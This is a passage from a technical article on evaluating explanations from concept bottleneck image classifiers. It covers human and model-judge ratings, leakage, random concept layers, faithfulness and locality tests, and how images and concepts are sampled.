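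The examples suggest one reason for the preference. Schrodi and colleagues show explanations from older models that contain "wealthy person" and "special occasion". They report that such models often list concepts associated with the class but absent from the image, especially when the model has classified the image wrongly.

### Letting models do the judging

Karadag and colleagues wanted to rank new CBMs without recruiting people each time, so they tested five small multimodal models as judges. All five are open-weight, so anyone can download and run them. The researchers gave each model one explanation at a time, along with the photograph, the true class and the predicted class, and the model scored the explanation with a whole number from 1 to 9. They then added each explanation's five scores and ranked the three explanations of each photograph by their totals.

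The table shows how often each way of judging ordered two explanations the same way as the people's majority answer. "Vote of the five" means each judge's scores count as one vote, either for one of the explanations or for a tie.

| Judge | Clear preferences only | Ties included |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of the five scores | 70.7% | 56.9% |
| Best single judge (Qwen3.5-9B) | 63.3% | 57.5% |
| Vote of the five | 51.5% | 51.4% |
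| Weakest single judge (Gemma4-E2B) | 45.5% | 44.3% |
| Random ranking | 50.0% | 34.9% |

The second chance level comes from counting the possible rankings. Three explanations, A, B and C, can be ranked in 13 ways if ties are possible. A is above B in five of these, below B in five, and level with B in three. Two random rankings therefore agree about A and B with probability

(5² + 5² + 3²) / 13² = 59/169 = 34.9%

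The weakest judge's 45.5% doesn't necessarily mean it did worse than guessing, because a single judge can easily give two explanations the same score, and a tie counts as a miss when people had a clear preference. Adding five judges' scores makes ties less common, which helps in the first column but not in the second, where people's ties count too. So part of the sum's advantage seems to come from breaking ties. When people's ties are included, Qwen3.5-9B alone does slightly better than the five judges together.

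The first column also covers the easier cases. Its percentages for each dataset fit a total of 297 comparisons on 99 photographs, those for which people had a clear preference in all three comparisons. Agreement with the summed scores rose to 83.3% where people were unanimous, but this figure may rest on only eight photographs. The results for the separate datasets were 67%, 89% and 89%, which would match 4 out of 6, 8 out of 9 and 8 out of 9 comparisons, at three comparisons per photograph.

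How often people agree with one another is a better standard for the model judges than chance. In the vote counts, when two people agreed, the third gave the same answer 63% of the time, with ties included. The summed scores matched people's majority answer 57% of the time. These figures cover somewhat different comparisons, but they suggest that the model judges agree with people slightly less than people agree with one another.

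The researchers also had the models compare two explanations directly, as the people had done. Swapping the order of the explanations changed the choice in 17% to 33% of comparisons, depending on the model. Scoring each explanation separately avoids this problem. It also lets the researchers add a new CBM to the ranking without comparing it with every older one.

The model judges were instructed to consider whether the concepts were relevant to the class, whether they covered different aspects of it, and whether the weights reflected "plausible discriminative importance". This last quality is called faithfulness in the instructions, but a judge that sees only the list and the photograph has no access to what the classifier computed. It can only rate whether the weights look sensible, so a convincing list that misrepresents the classifier could still score 9.

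### Explanation scores and accuracy

Karadag and colleagues then used the summed scores to rank five CBMs, including two that people hadn't judged. These are the results for the 100 ImageNet classes, with each model's score converted back to an average on the 1-to-9 scale.

| Model | Average explanation score | Classification accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CaBM | 6.9 | 75.1% |
| VLG-CBM | 5.4 | 73.2% |
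| CBM-Suite | 5.4 | 81.6% |
| LF-CBM | 5.0 | 72.0% |
| V2C-CBM | 4.0 | 84.1% |

V2C-CBM was the most accurate model but had the lowest explanation score. On the birds, it was the second most accurate and again had the lowest score. High accuracy does not guarantee a convincing explanation, at least according to these judges.

However, people never judged the top and bottom models on this list, so the largest differences have not been checked against human ratings. CaBM writes a caption for an image, then classifies the caption and takes its concepts from that text. Multimodal language models write similar captions, so they may rate this style higher than people would. A few hundred human comparisons between CaBM and the other models would test this.

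Some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. VLG-CBM and CBM-Suite differ by about 0.13 points on the sum of five scores, which can range from 5 to 45. On Places365, the best and worst of the three models differ by less than one point on the same scale. With 100 photographs per dataset, either order could easily reverse in a new sample. On the birds, VLG-CBM scored clearly higher than LF-CBM (5.7 against 4.9), although Schrodi and colleagues left VLG-CBM out of their user study because they said its explanations resembled those of LF-CBM.

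The scores also can't be used to work out how many explanations make sense, because people checked only the order of the explanations. If the model judges scored every explanation two points too high, the order would stay the same, and so would the agreement with people. So although the judges' instructions define 5 as an adequate explanation with noticeable gaps, LF-CBM's average doesn't show that its explanations are adequate.

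### Rating one explanation at a time

A rating can say whether an explanation is good enough without comparing it with another. Gong and colleagues asked 39 volunteers how far they agreed with three statements about each explanation, from 1 to 5. The statements were that the concepts were visually identifiable, that they faithfully described the image, and that they had a clear causal relationship to the prediction. ("Faithfully" here means true to the photograph, which is different again from what the word means for the model judges.)

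The study compared three sources of concepts: the researchers' full method, the same method without the step in which a language model scores and filters concepts, and the method of Yang and colleagues. Each volunteer rated explanations from two of these sources on five datasets, for a total of ten images and 30 answers. Each statement received an average of 26 ratings for each method on each dataset. The full method had the best ratings overall, despite its poor result on food, and the researchers report statistically significant differences between all pairs of methods.

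Part of the advantage over the unfiltered version is expected, because the filter favours visually identifiable concepts and so selects for much of what the volunteers rated. The result is good evidence that the filter works, but weaker evidence that the explanations are better in other ways.

An average rating also doesn't show what was wrong with an explanation. In the explanation for the foxglove, two of the three phrases describe things no photograph could show, while the third, "beautiful deep pink color", is easy to check. Volunteers gave the whole list one rating for visibility, so two people who agreed about every phrase could still answer 2 and 4 if one marked the list down for the bad phrases and the other was satisfied with the good one. Asking about each phrase first and then about the whole list would show how people combine their judgments of the phrases into one rating.

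The statement about causes is harder to judge than the other two. Volunteers can see whether a flower is pink but not what caused the model's prediction, so they are really judging whether pink petals would be a good reason to call a flower a foxglove. Even that can require expertise, although the researchers chose these datasets because people could judge them with common knowledge. Two of the five cover bird and flower species. Most people can check that a bird has "orange legs and feet", one of the concepts for Forster's tern, but few know whether this distinguishes it from other terns.

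Gong and colleagues also used only correctly classified images, which keeps the models' accuracy from affecting the ratings. But Schrodi and colleagues found that, in the older models, absent concepts were most noticeable when the model misclassified the image. Ratings of correct predictions alone are therefore likely to be more favourable than ratings of all of a model's explanations would be.

### Judging whether the model was right

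Panousis and Marcos (2026), in *Clarity*, gave people a task instead of asking for their opinion of the explanation. Each of 50 participants went through 30 images and, for each one, saw the active concepts and their contributions, with green for support and red for opposition. Based only on these concepts, they judged whether the model had classified the image correctly. Answers ran from "I'm almost sure it's WRONG" (−2) to "I'm almost sure it's RIGHT" (2). A model's trust score is the average of these answers.

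The trust score doesn't measure whether explanations help people catch mistakes. A model would get the highest score if its explanations convinced everyone that every prediction was right, including the wrong ones. People tended to trust the more accurate models slightly less (a correlation of −0.47), though this could be chance. A better measure would be the difference between people's average answer for correct predictions and their average answer for wrong ones. A model with persuasive but uninformative explanations would score about zero on this measure.

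Panousis and Marcos used the trust scores to test a metric they also call Clarity. (It has no connection with the clarity score of Dreyer and colleagues, which measures how similar a unit's images are.) It combines three numbers:

- sparsity, the share of all concepts that are inactive on an image
- precision, the share of the active concepts that human labels confirm for that image
- accuracy, the share of images the model classifies correctly

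Clarity is their harmonic mean:

Clarity = 3 / (1/sparsity + 1/precision + 1/accuracy)

A low value for any of the three sharply lowers the result, so a model can't make up for wrong concepts by classifying well. All three models in the table used the 312 labelled bird attributes as their concepts.

| Source of the concept scores | Accuracy | Sparsity | Precision | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
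| A predictor trained on human labels | 77.5% | 0.966 | 0.538 | 0.72 |
| CLIP's match between image and attribute | 76.4% | 0.956 | 0.183 | 0.38 |
| LF-CBM | 70.1% | 0.962 | 0.169 | 0.35 |

The first two models classify birds almost equally well, but more than half of the active concepts are right in the first and fewer than a fifth in the second. CLIP was barely better than chance at recognising these attributes. The classifier could still use its scores because they differ between species, even when the attributes' names don't describe the bird. (The comparison is hard on LF-CBM, since Oikarinen and colleagues designed it for much larger sets of concepts.)

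On SUN, a dataset of scenes with 102 labelled attributes, the most accurate model classified 65% of images correctly. Its explanation of each image contained about 45 activated attributes, but only about a tenth of them matched the labels. The model with the highest Clarity activated about 13 attributes per image, and about a third of them were right, but it classified only 56% of images correctly.

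Clarity's correlation with trust was 0.975, but the printed p-values imply that it was calculated from only eight models. Precision alone reached 0.940, and the geometric mean of the same three numbers reached 0.967. Eight models are too few to show which of these best predicts trust. The researchers also ran a regression in which Clarity predicted trust and sparsity added nothing, but they didn't test whether Clarity adds anything to precision. The better-supported finding is that people trust models whose active concepts are mostly right.

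Precision is useful for checking whether the concepts are in the image, although it needs concept labels that few datasets have. It doesn't account for how much each concept matters. In an example from Panousis and Marcos's study, a red bill contributes 1.22 to the class score and a white belly 0.0013, yet a mistake about either would lower precision equally. Precision also doesn't depend on the class label, so a visible but irrelevant concept counts as a success.

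### Helping people to classify

Another kind of task gives people the model's output and measures whether they classify images better. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026) describes such a test with two similar birds, Le Conte's sparrow and the Savannah sparrow. The concept bottleneck model uses six attributes that differ between the species. The researchers excluded attributes that people might interpret differently, such as main body colour, and used only photographs in which participants could see all the relevant body parts.

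In a pilot with 14 people, participants classified 73% of the birds correctly without help and 82% when they saw only the model's predicted label. An explanation would therefore have to raise accuracy above 82% to show that the concepts are useful. Comparing the full explanation with no help could make an improvement that came from the label look like an effect of the concepts.

The test also favours explanations that reveal mistakes. If the model gives the wrong label and lists a striped breast for a plain-breasted bird, a participant has a reason to overrule it. In a rating study, the same list would probably get a low score because it doesn't describe the photograph.

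The result can therefore depend heavily on how the study is designed. Take the explanation "nfl, stadium, soccer, crowd, districts" for a photograph of a football field, where "districts" is the odd word. In a direct comparison, people would prefer this list to one with two odd words, but might prefer one with none. Volunteers might rate it 4 out of 5, and people asked whether the model was right would probably say yes. It would barely help anyone classify the photograph, because most people already recognise a football field. An explanation for a photograph of a rare sparrow could help people classify it much better, even if they had never heard of half the concepts and would have rated the explanation poorly.

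### What knowing the label does

In the studies by Karadag and colleagues and by Gong and colleagues, judges saw the predicted class while they read the concepts. Judges need to know the class to decide whether a concept is related to it, but knowing it can affect their other judgments. For example, someone who reads "airport terminal" beside Rao and colleagues' photograph of a bus station expects planes, and may accept the concept "plane" without looking for one.

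Knowing the true class can have the opposite effect. Judges who also read "bus station" know that the prediction is wrong and may dislike any list that supports it, even one that makes the mistake easy to understand. When model judges compared two explanations of a wrong prediction, they were told to consider whether each revealed the confusion behind it. When they scored a single explanation, they were told to consider whether it justified the predicted class. A list can do one without the other, and the people in the study were asked only which explanation was more useful.

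Researchers could measure the effect of the label directly by asking two groups whether each concept is present in the photograph and showing only one group the predicted class. If 60% of the group that sees the label accepts "plane", but only 20% of the other group does, the label accounts for the difference. The researchers could then show everyone the class and ask whether each concept is related to it.

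They could also hide the photograph and the label, show people the list, and ask them to choose the class from several similar ones. "Nfl" and "stadium" should lead most people to choose "football field" over "soccer field" or "baseball field". People couldn't find the right class from a list such as "grass, sky, people", even though the list might seem reasonable once they know the label. The researchers would first have to remove concepts that repeat the class name, because these make the task trivial.

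Another check is to give judges a real list of concepts with a false label. If people rate the football-field list almost as highly when they believe the model predicted "soccer field", we can learn little from their ratings about why the model chose one class over the other. This check could be easy to run with model judges, which can score the same list under dozens of labels. A judge whose scores hardly change across labels would be a poor choice for ranking explanations.

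## Does an unrelated concept mean a bad explanation or a badly behaved model?

A judge who sees "forest" in the explanation for a photograph of a sparrow can reasonably mark it as unrelated, but that rating doesn't show whether the explanation or the classifier is at fault. The explanation is false if the classifier ignored the trees, but if the classifier used the trees behind the bird to help recognise it as a land bird, the explanation is true and the classifier is at fault.

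Most of the studies described so far measure whether people find an explanation convincing (its plausibility). They can't measure whether it reflects what the model computed (its faithfulness), because the people rating it never see that computation. Suppose a model relies on the background, and one method explains its decision with "sparrow, forest, crow" while another gives "sparrow, crow, parrot". People would probably prefer the list of birds, although it omits the reliance on the background, which is what a developer most needs to know about. A researcher who counts every unrelated concept as a failure of the explanation will therefore favour methods that make the model look more sensible than it is.

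### A classifier that relied on the background

In the bird experiment mentioned earlier, Rao and colleagues used a dataset with a built-in shortcut. In the training images of Waterbirds-100, every land bird appears on land and every water bird on water. The test images also include land birds on water and water birds on land, where a model that has learned the background will make mistakes. The researchers trained a version of DN-CBM on this task and kept only the five concepts with the largest weights for each class:

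- land bird: "sparrow", "parrot", "crow", "forest" and "clic"
- water bird: "gull", "ducks", "landing", "beach" and "canoeing"

Five of the ten names refer to birds. The researchers measured accuracy with all ten concepts, with only the bird concepts, and with only the other five.

| Concepts kept | All test images | Land birds on land | Land birds on water | Water birds on water | Water birds on land |
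|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | 82.8% | 98.6% | 71.3% | 93.3% | 57.5% |
| Five bird concepts | 89.4% | 96.8% | 86.6% | 91.4% | 71.3% |
| Five other concepts | 60.8% | 95.0% | 28.5% | 85.8% | 28.8% |

With only the non-bird concepts, the model classified birds mostly by their background. It classified 95% of the land birds on land correctly, but it misclassified more than 70% of the land birds on water as water birds. As a group, the non-bird concepts therefore accurately reflected a shortcut the model was using. Once the researchers had identified these concepts, they could remove them, which raised the accuracy for water birds on land from 57.5% to 71.3%.

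The experiment doesn't show what each odd concept did. The "clic" unit might detect woodland but have an unhelpful name, or it might contribute almost nothing. Removing each of the ten concepts in turn would show which, and would take only ten runs. The training data also had no exceptions to the link between bird and background, so the model was more likely than usual to learn the shortcut. The result therefore can't show how often odd concepts reveal shortcuts in ordinary classifiers.

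The bird concepts may also have depended on the background. With only those five left, the model still did 20 points worse on water birds when they were on land. One possible reason is that the "gull" and "ducks" units respond partly to water, because photographs of gulls often contain some. Rao and colleagues suspect the same kind of learned association behind "plane" for the bus station. Judges would accept "gull" for a water bird even if part of its contribution came from water in the image.

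### How a sensible name can hide leakage

Concept scores can also carry class information unrelated to the concepts' names. This is called leakage, and it is possible because the scores are usually continuous rather than yes-or-no.

Suppose two species of gull both have red bills. A "red bill" unit scores 0.90 on one species and 0.93 on the other, because it also responds slightly to the length of the legs. If the unit's weight for the second species is 50, the difference of 0.03 adds 1.5 to that species' logit, which could decide between the two. The explanation would then list "red bill", which is coherent, visible and related to the label. It would pass every check in the earlier sections, but the legs would have made the difference. (The numbers are invented.)

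Better training labels reduce the problem but may not remove it. In *VLG-CBM*, Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024) labelled the training images with an object detector. A language model generated visible features for each class, and the detector drew boxes around the ones it found in the images. The researchers discarded low-confidence boxes and any concepts the detector never found, which removed non-visual concepts such as "loud music". They then trained each concept unit to predict whether the detector had found its concept.

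However, the detector searches each image only for the concepts suggested for that image's class. If the suggestions for one species don't include a red bill, every photograph of that species is labeled "no red bill", even if the bill is red. The labels therefore contain information about the class as well as the image, and so will the output of a unit that learns them perfectly. Koh and colleagues introduced the same weakness when they replaced the labels on each bird image with the majority vote for its species.

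### Random concepts that classify well

If leakage can help a model classify, high accuracy doesn't show that the concept scores mean what their names suggest. Srivastava and colleagues proved an extreme version of this for an untrained concept layer.

Suppose a network turns an image into a vector z with d entries. A random concept layer computes k scores from it:

g(z) = W z

where W is a table of k × d random numbers. None of the scores stands for anything, but a final layer can still learn to compute a class from them. Now take any score that an ordinary linear classifier could compute directly from z, using weights w. On average over random tables, the squared error of the best imitation based on the random scores is at most

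λ × (1 − k/d) × ‖w‖² if k is less than d, and 0 otherwise

where λ is the variance of z in the direction in which it varies most. The limit on the error falls steadily as the number of concepts grows, and reaches zero when there are as many concepts as entries in z.

The reason is that each score is one equation about the entries of z. With d independent equations, the final layer can work out all d entries, and random equations are almost certain to be independent. The same argument applies to trained concepts. If a linear concept layer computes d independent scores, the final layer has access to everything in z, whatever names people give the scores. The "bottleneck" then restricts nothing. (The proof doesn't cover DN-CBM, whose ReLU discards negative values.)

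Srivastava and colleagues also tested random concept layers. When each class used many concepts, such a layer came close to the best possible accuracy on CIFAR-10. The table shows stricter tests, which limited each class to an average of five concepts.

| Dataset and underlying network | Random concepts | LF-CBM | VLG-CBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, CLIP | 25.4% | 31.4% | 60.4% |
| Birds, ResNet-18 | 68.9% | 53.5% | 75.8% |
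| ImageNet, CLIP | 18.0% | 52.9% | 59.7% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet | 41.5% | 60.3% | 73.2% |

Srivastava and colleagues recommend limiting the number of concepts to control leakage, and random concepts did much worse under that limit in most cases. But with ResNet-18 on the bird images, random concepts still gave the right answer 68.9% of the time and beat LF-CBM by 15 points. On ImageNet, random concepts also did better with a network already trained on its classes than with CLIP. If the vector already separates the classes well, many arbitrary combinations of its entries will too.

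This shows that someone could attach the names of sensible bird features to a random layer and get a classifier that looks respectable on accuracy alone. LF-CBM's concepts may still be meaningful, because LF-CBM trains its units to follow particular phrases, which can lower accuracy, and random units don't have that constraint. Anyone judging whether the names mean anything has to compare the classifier's accuracy with that of a random layer on the same network.

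### Do the listed concepts account for the decision?

To test how much the other concepts matter, Srivastava and colleagues kept only the five largest concept weights for each bird species and checked whether the predictions changed. In LF-CBM, 49% of predictions changed, as did 81% in LaBo, the model of Yang and colleagues. Only 0.12% changed in VLG-CBM, as expected, since training had already limited it to about five concepts per class.

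The test is only a rough guide to local explanations because it keeps the concepts with the largest weights for the class, rather than those that contributed most for each image. Still, it suggests that every contribution in a list can be correct while the list omits what decided between two classes.

When several non-linear layers lie between the concepts and the class, researchers also need to check the contributions themselves. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues did this in their deletion test of FaCT, using eight images from each of 50 ImageNet classes. They compared their contributions with two older measures, one of which, Sobol indices, is calculated by running the model with many combinations of concepts weakened or removed. They used a reduced version that still needed more than 32,000 runs per image, so the comparison may understate how well Sobol indices can work.

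In the early layers, deleting the few units that are active on every image made accuracy collapse. The researchers suspect that these units represent an average that the SAE needs to rebuild any vector. A judge would probably find no theme in such a unit and call it unrelated to every class. Yet the model depends on it, and it isn't a shortcut. An unrelated concept can therefore be something the model uses for all its decisions.

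Kumar and Ahuja object to deletion tests in general in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*. Setting a concept to zero may not remove it completely, and may disturb other concepts. It can also produce internal activity unlike anything the model handles on real images, which may make the model behave unpredictably. This objection applies to the always-active concepts in FaCT, because no real image lacks them. It matters little in the last layer of a linear CBM, where setting a concept to zero only subtracts its contribution. For the same reason, a deletion test there can't reveal much.

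Their alternative is to try to rebuild the model's output from the explanation. They study methods that explain an existing classifier by finding concepts in its last layer and giving each an importance for each class. For each class c, they compute

estimated logit(c) = sum over the concepts of (importance for c × concept score)

They do this for every class, convert the results into probabilities, and compare these with the model's own:

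error = ½ × sum over classes of |model's probability − estimated probability|

The error is 0 for a perfect match and 1 for the worst possible one. If the model gives three classes 70%, 20% and 10%, and the explanation implies 50%, 30% and 20%, the error is 0.2. The formula is deliberately simple, because the concepts wouldn't explain the decision if a reader needed complicated calculations to get from one to the other.

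To check their measure, Kumar and Ahuja applied it to explanations whose quality they knew. An explanation copied from the classifier's own final weights had an error of 0. The error rose to 0.862 when they randomized the importances and 0.883 when they also randomized the concepts. An older measure, which trains a small network to get from the concepts back to the classifier's internal vector, failed this check. In the version trained to predict classes, the network matched the classifier's top class on 9% of images for the perfect explanation and about 98% for the random one. As with the random concept layers, the network had learned class information during training that the explanation didn't provide.

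They then tested seven methods, each with five concepts per class, on a classifier of everyday objects. Errors ranged from 0.195, for an SAE, to 0.932. MCD, one of the older methods that Elisha and colleagues tested, had an error of 0.426. Its estimated top class matched the classifier's 99.4% of the time, but it poorly estimated how the other classes compared.

That standard may be too strict for someone who only wants to know why one class scored highly. Most of the methods find each class's concepts using images from that class, so their estimates for other classes are often very inaccurate. But a classifier chooses by comparing scores, so an explanation must also account for the second-highest score to show why the classifier chose the top class over that one.

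### Does a concept score depend on the right part of the image?

Kumar and Ahuja consider such checks unnecessary for models like CBMs, where the explanation is part of the model. They are right about the step from concept scores to the class, but a concept's score may still come from features other than those its name describes.

Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, tested this by changing parts of an image that should be irrelevant to a concept. They define a concept's local region as the smallest part of the input that is enough to identify it. For "red fruit", this would be the fruit, not the bowl or table. A model respects locality if a concept's score depends only on that region.

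They measured locality in three ways:

- They searched for the change outside the region that altered the concept score most, however unnatural the result.
- They looked for another image in the dataset with the same true value for the concept but a very different score.
- They covered a region belonging to some other concept and measured how far the score moved. They also covered the concept's own region, which should have a large effect.

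Suppose a "crowd" unit scores 0.8 on a photograph of a football field. Covering the crowd lowers the score to 0.3, and covering the goalposts lowers it to 0.75. The unit depends mainly on the crowd, as it should. If covering the goalposts lowered the score to 0.4, the unit would be using them as evidence of a crowd. (These scores are invented too.)

Raman and colleagues report that many concept-based models violate locality, even on data without shortcuts to learn. Each way of measuring locality has weaknesses. A search for the most damaging change may produce images that would never occur in practice. Comparing real images avoids this, but a small and a large crowd could deserve different scores even though both count as "crowd". Covering part of an image leaves an unnatural patch, although comparing the effects of relevant and irrelevant patches reduces this problem.

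The researchers point out that failures of locality differ from leakage. In the gull example, a "red bill" unit that responded to the exact shade of the bill would satisfy locality, but the shade could still leak the species. A "crowd" unit that relied on goalposts would fail the locality test even if it revealed nothing extra about the class.

In *SL-CBM*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) built a classifier intended to connect concepts to the right regions of an image. It produces a map for each concept as part of its calculation and combines the maps with scores for the whole image. They compared the maps with regions that people had marked in RIVAL-10, a dataset with ten classes and 18 labelled attributes. They also tested two other concept bottleneck models, PCBM and CSS.

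In the table, overlap is the area shared by the map and the marked region, divided by the total area the two cover. The last column is the shared area divided by the area of the map. Both measures are weighted by the model's classification accuracy.

| Model | Classification accuracy | Overlap | Share of map in the marked region |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCBM, ResNet-50 | 89.1% | 6.2% | 21.6% |
| PCBM, ViT | 90.2% | 4.7% | 13.9% |
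| CSS | 98.7% | 17.1% | 39.3% |
| SL-CBM | 99.1% | 16.2% | 44.6% |

Even the models that classified almost every image correctly produced maps that overlapped little with the marked regions. SL-CBM's maps stayed inside the regions more than the other models' maps did, but their overlap was slightly lower than CSS's. Zhang and colleagues show the older models' maps for the concept "horn" marking irrelevant parts of the picture.

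A poor map doesn't prove that a concept score relies on the wrong evidence. The researchers made the maps for PCBM and CSS with Grad-CAM, an approximate method, so some of the errors may come from Grad-CAM rather than the models. SL-CBM's maps are part of its calculation, but its scores for the whole image could still depend on evidence that the maps don't mark. Covering the marked region and checking whether the concept score changes would test more directly whether the score depends on that region.

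### What a judge can tell from the list

The table sorts four cases by whether the concept makes sense and whether it is faithful. Here, a concept is faithful if both its contribution and its name correctly describe what the model used.

| | Faithful | Unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| Makes sense | "Yellow" for a school bus in FaCT, which traces an exact contribution to the pixels behind it | "Red bill" attached to a random unit in a bird classifier |
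| Doesn't make sense | "Forest" for a land bird in the Waterbirds model, which relied on backgrounds | "Prague" for an arch bridge in Spain, when the unit responds to arch bridges |

A judge who sees only the list, the photograph and the label can usually choose the row but not the column. "Forest" and "Prague" both look unrelated to their labels, and the judge can't tell from the words alone that "forest" exposes a shortcut while "Prague" is a bad name. The units' top-activating images would make the difference clear by showing woodland for "forest" and bridges for "Prague". A researcher would still need to remove the concept or change the background to confirm that the woodland affects decisions.

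A judge should therefore record that a concept is unrelated without deciding whether the explanation or the model is at fault. Faults are harder to find when a concept has a sensible name, because nobody has a reason to investigate it. Researchers would need to test some of the concepts that judges accepted as well as those they rejected. For the "gull" unit, they could place the same gull on water and on grass and compare the two scores.

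## Which images and which concepts should be inspected?

A finding such as "80% of the listed concepts make sense" depends on which images and units the researchers inspected and how much of each explanation the judges saw. Changing any of these can change the figure, even if the judges would all agree about every concept.

### Choosing the images

Researchers often illustrate a model with examples they picked themselves. For a gallery of DN-CBM units, Rao and colleagues chose units whose direction closely matched the vector of the unit's name. Such units were the most coherent in their survey, so the gallery presents the model near its best. It shows that coherent units exist, but a random sample is needed to estimate how common they are.

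Karadag and colleagues used a rule to avoid picking favourable images. For each dataset, they drew 100 classes at random and then one image from each class. They repeated the draw until each of the three models in their human study had an accuracy within two percentage points of its accuracy on the full test set. With 100 images, an accuracy of 75% typically varies by about four points by chance, so most random samples would fail this check.

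The rule determines the share of mistakes in the sample, which matters because explanations tend to be worse when the prediction is wrong. In an invented example, suppose 85% of the listed concepts make sense when a model is right and 60% when it is wrong. A model with 80% accuracy would score 80% on a random sample, and one with 40% accuracy would score 70%. If judges saw only correct predictions, both would score 85%. The scores from the random sample reflect what users see, but they hide the fact that both models explain their correct predictions equally well. Researchers should therefore report results for correct and incorrect predictions separately.

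If a classifier is 75% accurate, a random sample of 100 images will contain only about 25 mistakes to study. A researcher interested in mistakes could instead draw 100 correct and 100 incorrect predictions, then weight the two results by how often the classifier is right and wrong to estimate the result for all images.

Inspecting one image per class also misses variety within a class and units that respond to only a few classes. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues show a "fox head" unit in FaCT that responds to only two of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. A random sample of 100 classes would have a 19% chance of including at least one of those two.

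The choice of images used to show judges what a unit means also matters. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) named 123 units of a scene classifier twice, using a different collection of labelled images each time. Sixty units received very different names, including one that was "pool table" with the first collection and "horse" with the second.

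The collections differ in what they show. Dogs, for example, appear in 12% of the images in one and 0.5% in the other. The unit could have two names because it responds to both pool tables and horses, but Ramaswamy and colleagues found that the name from one collection usually matched the unit poorly in the other. They recommend using images similar to those the classifier was trained on. For the same reason, judges should see top-activating images of the same kind as the photographs whose explanations they will assess.

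### Drawing units from the dictionary or from explanations

The units of an SAE are often called its dictionary. A researcher can assess the dictionary as a whole by drawing units evenly from it, as Parchami-Araghi and colleagues did for their user study. To assess what users see, the researcher can instead draw random images and inspect the units that contribute most to each decision.

The two methods can disagree about which unit is worse. In an invented example, an SAE has 1,000 units and a classifier lists five concepts for each image. Unit R has no theme but rarely appears in a list. Unit F responds to both fences and striped shirts and appears in most lists. Whichever of its two meanings is active usually suits the image and the label.

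| | Unit R (rare) | Unit F (frequent) |
|---|---|---|
| Lists containing the unit, per 100 images | 1 | 60 |
| Share of those appearances that make no sense | 100% | 30% |
| Appearances that make no sense, per 100 images | 1 | 18 |
| Chance that 100 units drawn evenly include it | 10% | 10% |
| Chance that the lists for 100 random images include it | 63% | Almost 100% |

A developer should repair F first because users encounter 18 times as many failures from F as from R, even though R is clearly the worse unit. A uniform random sample of 100 units would probably include neither.

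Sampling concepts evenly from the dictionary is still useful if the same dictionary will serve other tasks. Rao and colleagues used one SAE for four datasets, and a unit that rarely matters for classifying scenes could often matter for animals. For a single finished classifier, it is better to inspect the concepts that contribute most to its decisions.

The result of an even draw also depends on what counts as part of the dictionary. SAEs often contain "dead" units, which never activate, and others that activate very rarely. De Santis and colleagues, who built the skin lesion classifier, removed such units as long as the original classifier's performance barely changed. They then merged units with nearly identical names. On ImageNet, this reduced 8,192 units to 2,648 concepts. If 1,324 of those concepts were good, researchers could report that as 50% of the concepts or 16% of the original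 units.

### Units that contribute to every decision

In the early layers of two FaCT networks, Parchami-Araghi and colleagues found a few units that were active on every image. Removing these units made accuracy collapse in the deletion test. The researchers suspect the units store an average that the SAE always needs.

FaCT's design makes this plausible. Many SAEs have a bias, a constant that can store the average outside the concept units. For instance, the SAE used by De Santis and colleagues subtracts a learned constant from each vector before identifying concepts and adds it back afterwards. FaCT has no such constant, so some of its units may have to store the average instead.

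Parchami-Araghi and colleagues give another possible cause of nearly constant units. Their SAE keeps only a fixed number of the strongest activations at each position in the image, and it may repeatedly choose the same units. They also saw such units in early trials with the more usual kind of SAE, which penalises activity instead. When several trained SAEs performed similarly, they chose the one with fewer dead units and fewer units that were active on more than 60% of the internal vectors.

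An even draw would almost certainly miss these units. If an early layer had 8,192 units and three were always active, a draw of 100 would include at least one less than 4% of the time. In a sample of top contributors, the same units could fill three of the five places on every list. If judges found no theme in them, 60% of the listed concepts would fail, even though these units make up only 0.04% of the layer.

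Judges should assess always-active units once and report them separately. Developers could also compare each unit's contribution to the chosen class with its contribution to the runner-up. If a unit adds 2.0 to the logit for "football field" and 1.9 to the logit for "soccer field", it accounts for only 0.1 of the difference between them and would rank near the bottom of a list ordered by these differences. In FaCT, the unit could still be important, because removing it also changes the weights of the others.

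### How much of the decision does a list cover?

Studies often show the top five concepts, but five concepts can cover nearly all of one decision and less than half of another. De Santis and colleagues show how much the list leaves out by adding a line for the sum of all the other concepts. For a photograph of a bridegroom, their model's five largest contributions add up to 9.48, led by "bride in white wedding dress holding bouquet" with 4.07. The other 2,643 concepts together add 0.26, so the top five cover 97% of the total.

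Instead of fixing the number of concepts, researchers can fix the share of the decision and count how many concepts it takes to reach it. Rao and colleagues count concepts up to 90% of the logit. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues count up to 80% of the positive contributions, and De Santis and colleagues up to 95% of all contributions with the minus signs ignored. These counts aren't interchangeable. Suppose one decision has seven contributions:

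4.0, 2.0, 1.0, 0.5, 0.5, −1.0 and −2.0

The logit is 5.0, the positive contributions add up to 8.0, and the total without minus signs is 11.0.

| Target | Amount needed | Concepts needed |
|---|---|---|
| 90% of the logit, counting positive contributions from the largest down | 4.5 | 2 |
| 80% of the positive contributions | 6.4 | 3 |
| 95% of all contributions, ignoring signs | 10.45 | 6 |

The top two concepts add up to 6.0, or 120% of the logit, because later contributions lower the total. So anyone who claims that a list covers 90% of a decision has to say what the 90% is a percentage of.

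### From effective to contributing concepts

Researchers can also make explanations short by limiting the model during training. In their work on VLG-CBM, Srivastava and colleagues introduced the number of effective concepts (NEC), the average number of concepts connected to each class:

NEC = nonzero weights in the final layer / number of classes

An NEC of 5 allows an average of five concepts per class. Comparing models at the same NEC is fairer than comparing accuracy alone, because a model with more concepts per class can usually classify better, partly through leakage.

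The drawback is that NEC limits how many concepts a class can use across all its images, although a user sees only one image at a time. De Santis and colleagues give the example of ImageNet's pineapple class, which includes both peeled pineapples and pineapples in a field. These need different concepts. The limit is especially tight when there are few classes. With three classes, an NEC of 5 allows at most 15 concepts in the whole model.

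For this reason, they replaced NEC with the number of contributing concepts (NCC). For one image and one class, it uses the size of each contribution without its sign:

u(k) = |a(k) × w(k, c)|

After sorting these values from largest to smallest, it finds the smallest number n for which

u(1) + u(2) + … + u(n) ≥ τ × (sum of all the values)

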